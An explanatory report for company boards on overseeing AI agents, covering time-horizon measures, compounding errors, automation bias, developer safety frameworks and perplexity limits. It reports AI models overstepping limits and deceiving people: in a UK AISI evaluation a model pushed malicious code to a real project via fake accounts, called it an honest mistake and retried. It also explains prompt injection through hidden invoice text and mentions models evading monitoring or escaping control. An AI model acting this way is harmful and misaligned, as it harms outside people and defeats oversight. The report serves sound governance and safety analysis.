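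Some relevant data exist but are secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so releasing it might not have settled the argument. But without it, outsiders can't compare Anthropic's experience with OpenAI's, and Naam's critics can reply that Anthropic may be further ahead.

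Randomised experiments avoid some of these problems. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same program for training an AI model run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

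The pilot covered one technical task and compared two models only with each other, so it can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. But its result is in a unit a finance director can use. Converting a time horizon into a figure like that is difficult. Kwa says it would require records of how long people spend writing instructions, waiting for the agent, checking its output and doing parts of the work themselves.

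### What a company can infer

A large rise in the published horizon is a good reason for a company to repeat its own tests. If the wholesaler's vendor switches the agent to a model with three times the horizon, the new model is probably better at structured digital work, and the old trial results are out of date. A 20% rise is almost no evidence of improvement, because the margin of error is much larger than that.

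The tripled horizon does not mean that the wholesaler can hand over tasks three times as long. Kwa makes a similar point about automation in general: a model that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes a person longer. Kwa also says that when mistakes are costly and hard to spot, some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. Paying suppliers is work of this kind, and even at 98%, the agent would fail on about eight of the wholesaler's 400 invoices every day.

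A horizon shorter than the proposed task can also serve as a warning. METR's test conditions are generally easier for an agent than those in an office, with clear instructions and nobody trying to deceive it. If a vendor proposes an agent for two-day disputes and its model has an 80% horizon of four hours on METR's tasks, the vendor should have to explain why it expects the agent to do better with the wholesaler's suppliers. If the horizon is longer than two days, the wholesaler still needs to try the agent on its own disputes, because METR's number doesn't measure performance on them.

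## What must leaders understand before they scale up AI agents?

Scaling up AI agents means giving them more tasks, more access or less human review. Before a company does this, its leaders need to know what the agents can access, how often they fail at whole tasks, and what happens when they fail. Many companies seem to be going ahead without that knowledge. *AI agents are testing corporate governance* (Gibson, 2026) reports on an IBM survey of more than 3,200 senior executives in eight countries in Europe and the Middle East. In the survey, 35% said they had agents in production, and only 37% said their governance system was designed to scale with them.

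Eight in ten also said that an AI-related incident had reached their "board or C-suite" in the past year. Only 40% of those organisations reported changing their AI policy in response. The first figure may be less alarming than it sounds. The C-suite includes all top executives, so an incident that the chief information officer handled alone would count. IBM's definition of an incident covers data leaks and bad decisions as well as agent failures. IBM also sells AI agents and software for governing them, so it benefits when executives worry about governance.

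Of the executives, 56% said their companies press ahead within agreed risk limits when agents spread faster than the rules for them, and a third said theirs wait. Pressing ahead can be reasonable, but the quality of the limits depends on what leaders knew when they set them. Six gaps in that knowledge matter most.

### Which agents the company runs and what they can reach

An employee can often connect an AI agent to a work mailbox in a few minutes by logging in, without telling anyone in purchasing or security. The agent can then read and send whatever the employee can. Suppose a buyer at the wholesaler sets one up to answer suppliers' questions. If the buyer's account can also edit supplier records, the company now has a second agent that can change bank details, and the board's limits on the invoice agent don't cover it.

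Agents also arrive inside software the company already uses. In McKinsey's *The board's role in managing emerging AI risks*, Manjula Talreja, a director of several software companies, says AI is now part of every program "whether we know it or not". In IBM's survey, 54% of executives admitted gaps in how their governance covered AI at vendors and partners, and only 21% monitored that risk continuously. These figures don't cover agents that staff set up themselves, which executives could not report if they didn't know about them.

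An attacker can get in while an employee is still looking for an AI tool. In June 2026 an engineer at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance searched online for an AI coding product and downloaded an installer that attackers had altered, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). This was the first step towards the $6.34 billion theft in October.

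A board can ask which agents can change a record, send a message or spend money, and how the company searched for unregistered ones. The second question matters more, because a search that found some unregistered agents is more reassuring than a list from a company that never looked.

### How errors compound

If an agent has to get every step of a task right, its chance of finishing correctly is its reliability per step, multiplied by itself once for each step:

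P(whole task correct) = pⁿ

Here p is the chance of getting one step right and n is the number of steps. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, a 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% |

To complete 99% of 100-step tasks, an agent needs to get 99.99% of its steps right. Errors also add up in short tasks. The invoice agent takes about five steps to open, check and pay an invoice. If it got 99% of steps right, it would get about 20 of the day's 400 invoices wrong.

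The formula assumes that every step is equally risky and that the agent never fixes a mistake, but real agents fix some. An agent that noticed and fixed half of its mistakes would complete 61% of 100-step tasks instead of 37%. OpenAI's October 2026 figures also suggest that errors compound more slowly than the formula predicts. Its agents succeeded on 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks. The formula would then predict about 21% on tasks twice as long, but the agents achieved 35%.

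So the 37% illustrates the problem but shouldn't be used to forecast how any particular agent will perform. To get the real figure, a company can ask, "Of the last few hundred complete tasks, how many ended correctly without anyone stepping in?" If a vendor answers that the agent reads invoices with 99% accuracy, that figure covers only one step of the task.

### How well people catch an agent's mistakes

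Companies often count on a person to catch an AI agent's mistakes. But people tend to accept a computer's suggestion even when they have the evidence to reject it, a habit psychologists call automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

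Those radiologists could see the scan itself, whereas the clerk who approves payments at the wholesaler sees one line of the agent's summary and has 72 seconds to decide.

People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered images for tools, much as airport staff screen luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If the invoice agent made four mistakes a day and the clerk missed 30% of them, about 75 bad payments would get through each quarter, compared with about 18 if the clerk missed 7%. Checking invoices is a different task, so the real rates could be quite different. But the finding suggests that human review adds less protection as an agent improves, even if the total number of mistakes falls.

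The rarity of errors also affects how a company should test its reviewers. If half the invoices in a trial were wrong, the clerk would look much better than in normal work. Leaders can therefore ask managers, "When you slipped known errors into the normal queue, about as rarely as real ones occur, what share did reviewers catch?"

### Capable agents can do harmful things nobody asked for

An agent that can't finish a task by the permitted route may try another. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, saw a serious case in July 2026. It had set seven models hacking challenges inside simulated networks, for a total of 122 runs. In ten of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of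 the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says the model took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 failed to solve the challenge by permitted means. It then submitted malicious code to a real, unrelated software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. An outside developer warned that the code was malicious. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model called the problem an "honest mistake", made it look fixed, and tried to add the malicious code again. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

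AISI had left internet access open and turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules. An accounts department would not switch off a model's safeguards, but people at work do give agents impossible tasks. AISI says the model behaved this way even in some runs where it had what it needed to solve the challenge properly.

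In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation for AISI. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With all 16 included, Mythos 5 usually said when asked that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every sample. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

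Six of the seven models in that experiment often attacked in situations where they would say an attack was harmful. When the researchers simply asked whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. Even so, a company learns little about how an agent will behave by watching the agent answer policy questions correctly in a sales demonstration.

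Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 other simulated challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, though Astra usually stated in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never tried, but GPT-5.5's reasoning for holding back mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account, and seldom mentioned the harm or the rules. An agent may therefore behave well in a trial because it lacks the access to do otherwise, and a company that scales up its use of the agent will give it more access.

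Newer Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have helped, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved better because they recognised the test. Incidents this serious seem to be rare. After four similar incidents in its own cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic had its model Claude review 9.2 million records of model activity that an earlier scan had flagged. It found no others as serious, though the search relied on Claude to recognise them.

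All of AISI's evidence comes from hacking challenges, so it can't show how often an agent in an accounts department would misbehave. But if managers told the invoice agent to clear every mismatch by Friday, it might do something similar but milder, such as editing the purchase orders until they matched the invoices. Directors should ask, "What did the agent do when you blocked the permitted way to finish its task?"

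### How an attacker can turn a company's AI tool against it

An AI agent inside a company often has access that an outsider would need weeks to obtain. An attacker who takes over an employee's computer may be able to use the agent as that employee. Attackers can also use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that the agent will read. For example, an invoice could contain white text on a white background that tells the agent to treat a new bank account as verified. The wholesaler's agent opens 400 documents a day from outsiders, so attackers would have many chances to try this.

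The Binance theft involved a hijacked computer. After an engineer's computer was infected in June, the exchange replaced it and reset the passwords, but the attackers had already learned who worked with whom. In September they approached another engineer, who was looking for a job. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes interviews for a company that did not exist, including a video call with its supposed chief executive. The engineer then downloaded a coding test that contained malware.

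On October 20, the attackers used this computer and Binance's internal AI tools to reach the devices of two engineers who worked on its wallets, the systems that hold its cryptocurrency. On one device they found a digital pass that let them deploy software inside the exchange. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that approves wallet transactions. They took 233 million XRP in four minutes, then moved on to other cryptocurrencies. EconoTimes puts the total at about $6.34 billion and says the transfers bypassed the usual withdrawal process. The FBI blamed a North Korean group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*), and North Korea denied the accusation.

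Most of these methods are older than AI agents. Neither Constantin nor EconoTimes explains exactly what the AI tools did, so the theft might have succeeded without them. But Binance rebuilt the tools afterwards, which suggests it considered them part of the problem. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the day after the theft, pointed to an engineer's laptop, and the role of the AI tools emerged only on November 3.

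The board should ask, "If an attacker controlled this agent tonight, how much could it spend, change or read before someone stopped it?" The answer needs to include an amount of money and the number of minutes it would take to stop the agent, not just a list of the company's security products.

### Who answers for the agent, and what it costs to stop

When a clerk pays the wrong supplier, everyone knows who the clerk's manager is. Responsibility for an AI agent can be less clear, because a finance chief may have wanted it, a technology chief may have installed it, and a vendor may be able to replace the model it runs on. Each can reasonably believe that someone else is monitoring it.

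In IBM's survey, 98% of executives said their organisation had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. Yet when asked who was responsible for an agent's bad outcomes, only 17% gave the most common answer, the chief information or technology officer. The other 83% may still have someone responsible, since companies can sensibly choose different executives. The answers about legal liability for serious harm are more worrying. Twenty percent would divide it between the vendor and the company using the system, 14% would place it on the vendor, and 19% said it needed a regulatory framework that doesn't adequately exist yet. A company that expects its vendor to pay should check whether the contract requires it. The contract should also specify how much notice the vendor must give before changing the model.

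An agent becomes harder to stop as the company comes to depend on it. Processing the day's 400 invoices by hand, at ten minutes each, would take more than eight full-time clerks. In the first month, the wholesaler could put the old team back to work. Two years later those people have left, and the company has lost their knowledge of which suppliers always bill twice. A finance chief who doubts the agent but would have 400 unpaid invoices without it will be tempted to leave it running.

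In IBM's survey, 29% of respondents expected to need a way to halt agents immediately across the company. Stopping an agent is easier than keeping the business running without it. In the McKinsey discussion, Deneen DeFiore, head of information security at United Airlines, asks whether companies have people trained to keep things going when something fails. The wholesaler's board could test its readiness by asking who can switch the agent off tonight, who would pay the suppliers tomorrow, and what the vendor must tell the company before changing the model.

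### Courses and hands-on use

A course can teach directors general ideas, such as how errors compound and why reviewers miss rare mistakes. Hands-on use of AI shows them how convincing a wrong answer can look. BCG recommends that directors build simple tools themselves and says many boards have hired AI coaches, but it offers no evidence that either practice improves boards' oversight of AI.

Some training in how to use AI may backfire. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which BCG consultants worked on a business problem designed so that GPT-4 would probably lead them to the wrong answer. About 85% of those working without AI got it right, compared with 70% of those who had GPT-4 and 60% of those who had GPT-4 and a short training in how to use it. The training taught people to write better instructions for the model, which may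 have made them trust it more. GPT-4 is an old model now, but a course that only teaches directors to get more out of AI could still have this effect, so they also need practice with cases in which the AI is wrong.

BCG suggests that directors see how the company uses AI and talk to frontline employees, which seems better suited to oversight. A director who spent an hour beside the wholesaler's clerk would see how much the clerk can check in 72 seconds.

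### Outside advisers

An outside adviser can give the board a second opinion on what managers tell it about AI. For example, Anthropic and AISI both examined the Mythos 5 incident and agreed that newer models behaved better, but they disagreed about why. Someone who read only Anthropic's assessment might have put more faith in the improved training.

Advisers have their own interests, and a consulting firm that hopes to be hired to install the agents is a poor choice to judge whether the agents are safe. The board should choose and pay the adviser itself, and ask for records of the agent's failures as well as management's slides.

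### Does one expert director help?

Supporters of appointing AI experts argue that a board can't question what it doesn't understand. An expert can notice when a report gives accuracy per step but the board needs the result for the whole task, and can tell when a manager avoids a question. BCG's *The CEO's Guide to Closing the AI-Knowledge Gap with Your Board* (2026) suggests a temporary committee of three or four directors with more AI knowledge, who "represent the rest of the board" and question management more closely. Guy Gecht, who chairs the board of Logitech, told McKinsey's panel that it isn't realistic for every director to be highly technical, but boards need enough "collective fluency" to keep up.

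If one director is an AI expert, the others may stop asking questions. When the expert says the invoice agent is ready, a retired banker may hesitate to ask who will notice a fraudulent request to change a supplier's bank details, although the banker probably knows more about payment fraud than the expert. Company law doesn't always excuse such deference, as the directors in Australia's Centro case found.

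The studies that link AI-savvy boards to higher profits can't show that the expertise caused them, because successful companies may attract more experts. Research on financial experts gives some guidance. In *Financial expertise of directors* (2008), Güner, Malmendier and Tate found that bankers on boards influenced companies' decisions, but not always to shareholders' benefit. When commercial bankers joined, companies borrowed more, and the extra money went mainly to companies with good credit and poor investment opportunities. An AI expert who works for or invests in a vendor could have a similar conflict of interest.

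An independent expert is probably worth having if the whole board still makes the decision. One way to check that it does is to ask a director other than the expert to explain, before the vote, what the agent is allowed to do and how the company would find out if it went wrong. If no other director can, the board isn't ready to approve the agent.

### Rehearsing an incident

In a rehearsal, directors and executives work through an invented failure hour by hour. Gecht described a less formal version. After another company's faulty software update caused a global IT outage in 2024, Gecht asked colleagues on two company boards how they could avoid the same problem. The question led to a review of their own crisis plans.

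IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2023) found that breaches cost $1.49 million less on average at organisations that did a lot of incident planning and testing than at those that did little. Rehearsal may not explain the whole difference, because well-run companies probably rehearse more and also have better security. IBM also sells incident response services. But a rehearsal can immediately reveal that nobody knows how to switch the agent off.

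The wholesaler could begin its exercise at eight on a Monday morning, with a supplier calling to ask why it hasn't been paid. In the scenario, the agent has been sending money to a fraudster since Friday evening. The participants are first told that the cause is a clerk's stolen password, with no mention of the agent. They have to find out what else the agent has paid, decide whether to stop it, and get the day's other invoices paid without it.

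## How do AI developers tie decisions to measured capability?

The leading AI developers publish policies on what they will do when their models reach certain levels of ability. California already requires large developers to do this, and New York will from January 2027. Anthropic once used task length to define one of these levels, but models surpassed that level in less than two years. Developers now disagree about what to measure instead.

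### Danger, sign and response

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own. These policies are known as frontier safety frameworks, and most of them work the same way.

A developer first names an ability that could lead to a catastrophe, such as automating AI research so fast that people can't check each new model before it helps build the next. Waiting to see whether a model has that ability would be unsafe, so the developer chooses an earlier sign that it can measure. It then writes down what it must do when the sign appears, such as protecting the model better against theft or delaying its release.

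Developers write down their limits early because a finished model may be worth billions of dollars and a rival may be only weeks behind. Executives who chose a limit then would be tempted to pick one the model had not reached.

The sign also has to appear well before the danger. Suppose a developer considers a time horizon of 40 hours dangerous and tests its models every six months. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about 3.2 times between tests. A model that measured 13 hours at one test could pass 40 hours before the next, so the warning level should be no higher than about 12 hours.

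### The two-to-eight-hour checkpoint

Anthropic's policy of October 2024 included a checkpoint for models that could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Reaching it committed Anthropic to test the model more thoroughly and speed up its preparations, but did not automatically trigger stronger safeguards. The later danger was a model that could do the whole job of a junior researcher at the company. Much of that job consists of tasks that take a few hours, so a model that could finish them alone would be partway to doing it.

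Whether a model had passed the checkpoint depended heavily on the success rate used to measure its time horizon. At a 50% success rate, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of two hours by April 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours by February 2026, which is above the top of the range. But at 80%, Opus 4.6's horizon was only about 1 hour 10 minutes, which is below the bottom of the range. The best models of November 2026 probably have an 80% horizon of four to seven hours on METR's tasks, which would put them within the range even by the stricter standard.

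METR used task length in a similar way when it evaluated GPT-5 for OpenAI in August 2025. It considered whether the model could speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, survive outside its developer's control, or sabotage AI development. One of its main reasons for thinking these dangers unlikely was GPT-5's short horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. The working-week horizon that METR reported in November 2026 is more than ten times as long, even using METR's later, higher estimate for GPT-5, so a developer today needs a different reason to argue that its best model is safe.

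### From hours to research speed

Anthropic now focuses more on how much AI speeds up the company's own research. This speedup is more closely tied to the danger Anthropic worries about, but it is harder to measure because nobody knows how fast the same researchers would have worked without AI.

One tool for this is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Anthropic introduced in its policy evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index uses item response theory, a statistical method that places models and benchmarks on the same scale of difficulty. Passing a hard benchmark raises a model's score more than passing an easy one, and a model can get a score without taking every test. Anthropic can therefore add harder benchmarks as models improve, which helps with the problem METR had when its tasks became too easy. But a score of 149 means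 little to most directors, who can more easily picture a two-hour task.

### Who decides

Managers usually make the first decision, and a board or trust oversees them.

Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decided whether to go ahead with a model, but they had to show their decision and the evidence to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before proceeding. The trustees are independent of management and investors and hold no shares in the company (Anthropic, 2026). Kahn (2026) says the trust controls Anthropic's board and predicts that the company's share offering will put growing pressure on this arrangement. Shareholders who paid for growth may well object if the trustees support a long delay.

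Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. Google DeepMind belongs to Google and has no comparable trust. Its February 2025 framework assigned internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council to review plans when a model reached a warning level. These bodies are made up of company employees, so they are less independent than a trust or a committee of outside directors.

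A developer can also rewrite its own policy. Anthropic put three new versions into effect from April 29 to July 8, 2026, ending with version 3.4. Frequent changes are partly a good sign, because a policy that still relied on the 2024 checkpoint would be out of date. But they make it harder to tell whether a company kept its promise or changed it. Anthropic publishes a marked-up copy of each recent version, so outsiders can at least see what it changed. It also has a policy that protects employees who report breaches.

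### What METR saw at Anthropic

Directors who see only management's evidence can't easily judge its quality. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too crudely worded to show much. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

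From August 12 to October 29, METR had much wider access. Anthropic showed METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics, and figures on computing power and staffing. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. It didn't ask to use the unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for evaluations, although AI companies let it use their models for free.

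Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and easily graded results. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the team would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The index gave 1.9, but other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave between 1.1 and 2.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration, and roughly guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of it.

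Employees gave much higher estimates in informal polls, saying the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these polls little weight. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for the results, and many experiments lead nowhere. A board that hears its accounts staff are "five times faster" with an agent should ask whether the month's accounts close any sooner.

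The size of the speed-up mattered because Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In its private report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from numbers in that report that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but it made an estimate very close to two seem clearly below it. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's view that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration.

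METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Because the speed-up in R&D is so uncertain, a rule that applies only once the company is sure its models have crossed the threshold will probably apply too late.

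### What the public could not see

Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from the public assessment, but METR kept control of its methods and conclusions. METR also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether any finding depended on it. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. McCandlish called the details commercially sensitive and repeated the company's argument that publishing them could speed up other developers. The second reason is serious, because publishing a faster way to build AI could worsen the problem METR was studying. The redactions still leave outsiders relying on METR's judgement.

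METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 had much smaller redactions. Sato, who works at METR, said they covered details of a safety checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and background on an interim report, and that none of them affected the conclusions. The difference is partly that METR could test GPT-5 from the outside, while the pace of a company's research is visible only in its internal records.

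The redactions applied to the public post, so they were no reason for Anthropic to withhold the evidence from its own directors and trustees. An outside review can help a board that reads the full version, even if the public sees little of it.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a simpler measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Developers would compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. They would agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough.

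A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The formula is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

- N is the number of tokens in the test text.
- pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next at position i.
- Σ means adding up ln pᵢ, the natural logarithm of that probability, over all N tokens.

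A model that always gave the correct token a 25% chance would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better predictions lower the perplexity. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called "loss", instead.

Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from a huge amount of text. Pachocki argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from this stage and that later methods mainly put it to use.

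Perplexity has an advantage over computing power, the measure California uses to decide which developers its law covers. If a developer finds a more efficient way to train, its models improve without more computing power, so a limit on computing power would not catch the improvement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric to track and build limits around.

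OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, argued more broadly for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and praised OpenAI for sharing its data, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

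The measure leaves out everything a model learns in reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange by 凤凰网科技, includes the figures Kaplan used. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

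OpenAI's graph supports this objection. Mowshowitz notes that it shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. METR estimates that GPT-5, released between the two, has a time horizon about 60 times GPT-4's.

Kaplan also argued that a developer could, with almost no effort, make its loss look worse without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model trained never to produce the letter Z. The model would give Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick but might miss a subtler one, and Pachocki did not say who would judge.

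Third, Kaplan argued that a limit on pretraining would push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to make models behave in ways people don't want. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for this stage and says it has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan would keep loss as a measure, alongside the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

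### How much would a perplexity limit slow progress?

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much progress happens outside pretraining by comparing downloadable models from different dates that had the same perplexity. Their capability scores still rose about 52% as fast as those of the best downloadable models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If leading companies' private models behave the same way, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov thinks this is far from certain, partly because companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

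Larsen and colleagues support the proposal anyway, though they prefer other ways of slowing down. Their larger worry is that researchers would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force. A company could then use all those discoveries at once and catch up quickly if it broke the limit or everyone agreed to lift it.

Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies because they divide text into tokens differently. If one company's tokens are twice as long, a perplexity of 4 becomes 16 for the same skill at prediction. Pachocki also listed this problem, but Larsen and colleagues think an independent group could fairly easily solve it with a shared set of test data.

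On balance, Kaplan is right that loss can't serve as the only limit. The comparison of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 shows this even if Anthropic's index is only roughly accurate. But Kaplan and Pachocki disagree less than they appear to, because neither wants to rely on loss alone. Deciding who would check the numbers is a harder problem.

### Which objections apply to time horizons?

A time horizon avoids Kaplan's main objection, because METR tests the finished model with its tools. It has several of the other weaknesses.

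| Objection to perplexity | Does it apply to time horizons? |
|---|---|
| It misses what a model learns after pretraining | No |
| A developer can make a model look weaker than it is | Yes, for example by testing it with poor tools or too little computing |
| Companies' figures are hard to compare | Less so, because METR runs the same tasks on each model |
| A limit encourages other, riskier methods | Possibly, if developers concentrate on abilities the tasks don't cover |
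| Unused progress builds up behind a limit | Yes |

METR reduces the risk of gaming by choosing the tools itself and checking that the model had enough computing power to finish, but these safeguards work only if an outsider runs the test. A developer that faces a limit wants a low score, while a vendor selling an agent wants a high one and could get it by training the model on tasks similar to those in the test.

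Time horizons are also available later than loss. A developer can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, while METR needs at least a week or two with a working model to measure its time horizon. Perplexity can also keep measuring improvement after models can do every task in a set, though nobody knows how low it can go.

### What a company that uses AI can borrow

The same order of steps would work well for the wholesaler's board. It could start with a harm, such as paying a fraudster, then choose a sign that the risk is rising, and decide in advance what managers must do when they see that sign. A board that starts with a number, such as a two-hour limit, may never work out what the limit is meant to prevent.

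Boards can also learn from Anthropic's experience with its factor of two. They need to decide beforehand what happens when a result is too close to call, because managers who want to go ahead will tend to read 1.97 as "below 2". Every limit needs a review date too, since the indicator it relies on may stop working long before the danger has gone.

A deployer could copy METR's terms when it hires an outside tester. The wholesaler's finance chief might have a good reason to keep some details out of a report that suppliers will see. But the tester should be free to say that details were left out and whether they change the conclusion. The directors should get the full report.

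Developers' measures are poorly suited to the wholesaler. Perplexity is almost useless to it, since a model that predicts text slightly better may be no better at spotting a false bank account. The speed of AI research matters to the wholesaler only because its vendor may replace the model more often. The levels in developers' frameworks are also far too high, because they are meant to prevent catastrophes, and the wholesaler could lose $3 million to an agent that is far below all of them.

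A developer can delay or withdraw a model it is worried about, while a company that buys an agent can only change what it allows the agent to do. But the buyer has better evidence. The wholesaler makes 400 payments a day and can count how many were wrong, whereas Anthropic has to estimate the risk of a disaster that has never happened.

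## How can a board set a threshold on task length?

A board can limit the length of task an agent may take on before a person checks the result, and allow longer tasks only after the agent passes tests on the company's own work. No published guide for boards appears to give a number for this limit. The "bright lines" that Evans and colleagues suggest for agents come closest, but their thresholds would be sums of money. None of the six actions in PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* concerns task length. The research firm Forrester tells technology leaders to "bound and control" autonomy instead of maximising it, but gives no figure in hours.

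The policy below for the wholesaler is therefore a worked design, not established practice. Another company would need to put in its own figures.

### Four things a limit could apply to

| Limit on | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Published horizon of the model | Large changes in what AI models can do | The company's own work, and what the company allows |
| Horizon on the company's own tasks | Trouble with its suppliers, records and software | Rare events, and changes after the test |
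| Delegated task length | Managers handing over bigger jobs, which one failure can spoil | Quick harmful acts, and one mistake repeated across many short tasks |
| Unattended running time | Mistakes that repeat overnight or over a weekend | How much the agent does in an hour |

Published horizons are free to look up, but they depend heavily on who chose the tasks. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which adapted METR's idea to a different benchmark, puts GPT-5's horizon at 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.6 to 24.1 hours. METR's figure is 3 hours 34 minutes, and its interval ends at 8 hours, so the two ranges don't overlap. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to maths problems, concludes that horizons are "benchmark-specific" summaries, not constants of a model.

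Tying permission directly to the published figure would create a worse problem, because the limit could rise without any director deciding that it should. If a board let agents take tasks up to a quarter of the best published horizon, and horizons grew tenfold in a year, managers could then delegate tasks ten times as long. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, a framework written at ExxonMobil, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) warn that autonomy levels tied to particular benchmarks risk becoming obsolete or misleading. They treat capability only as an upper limit on what a company should allow.

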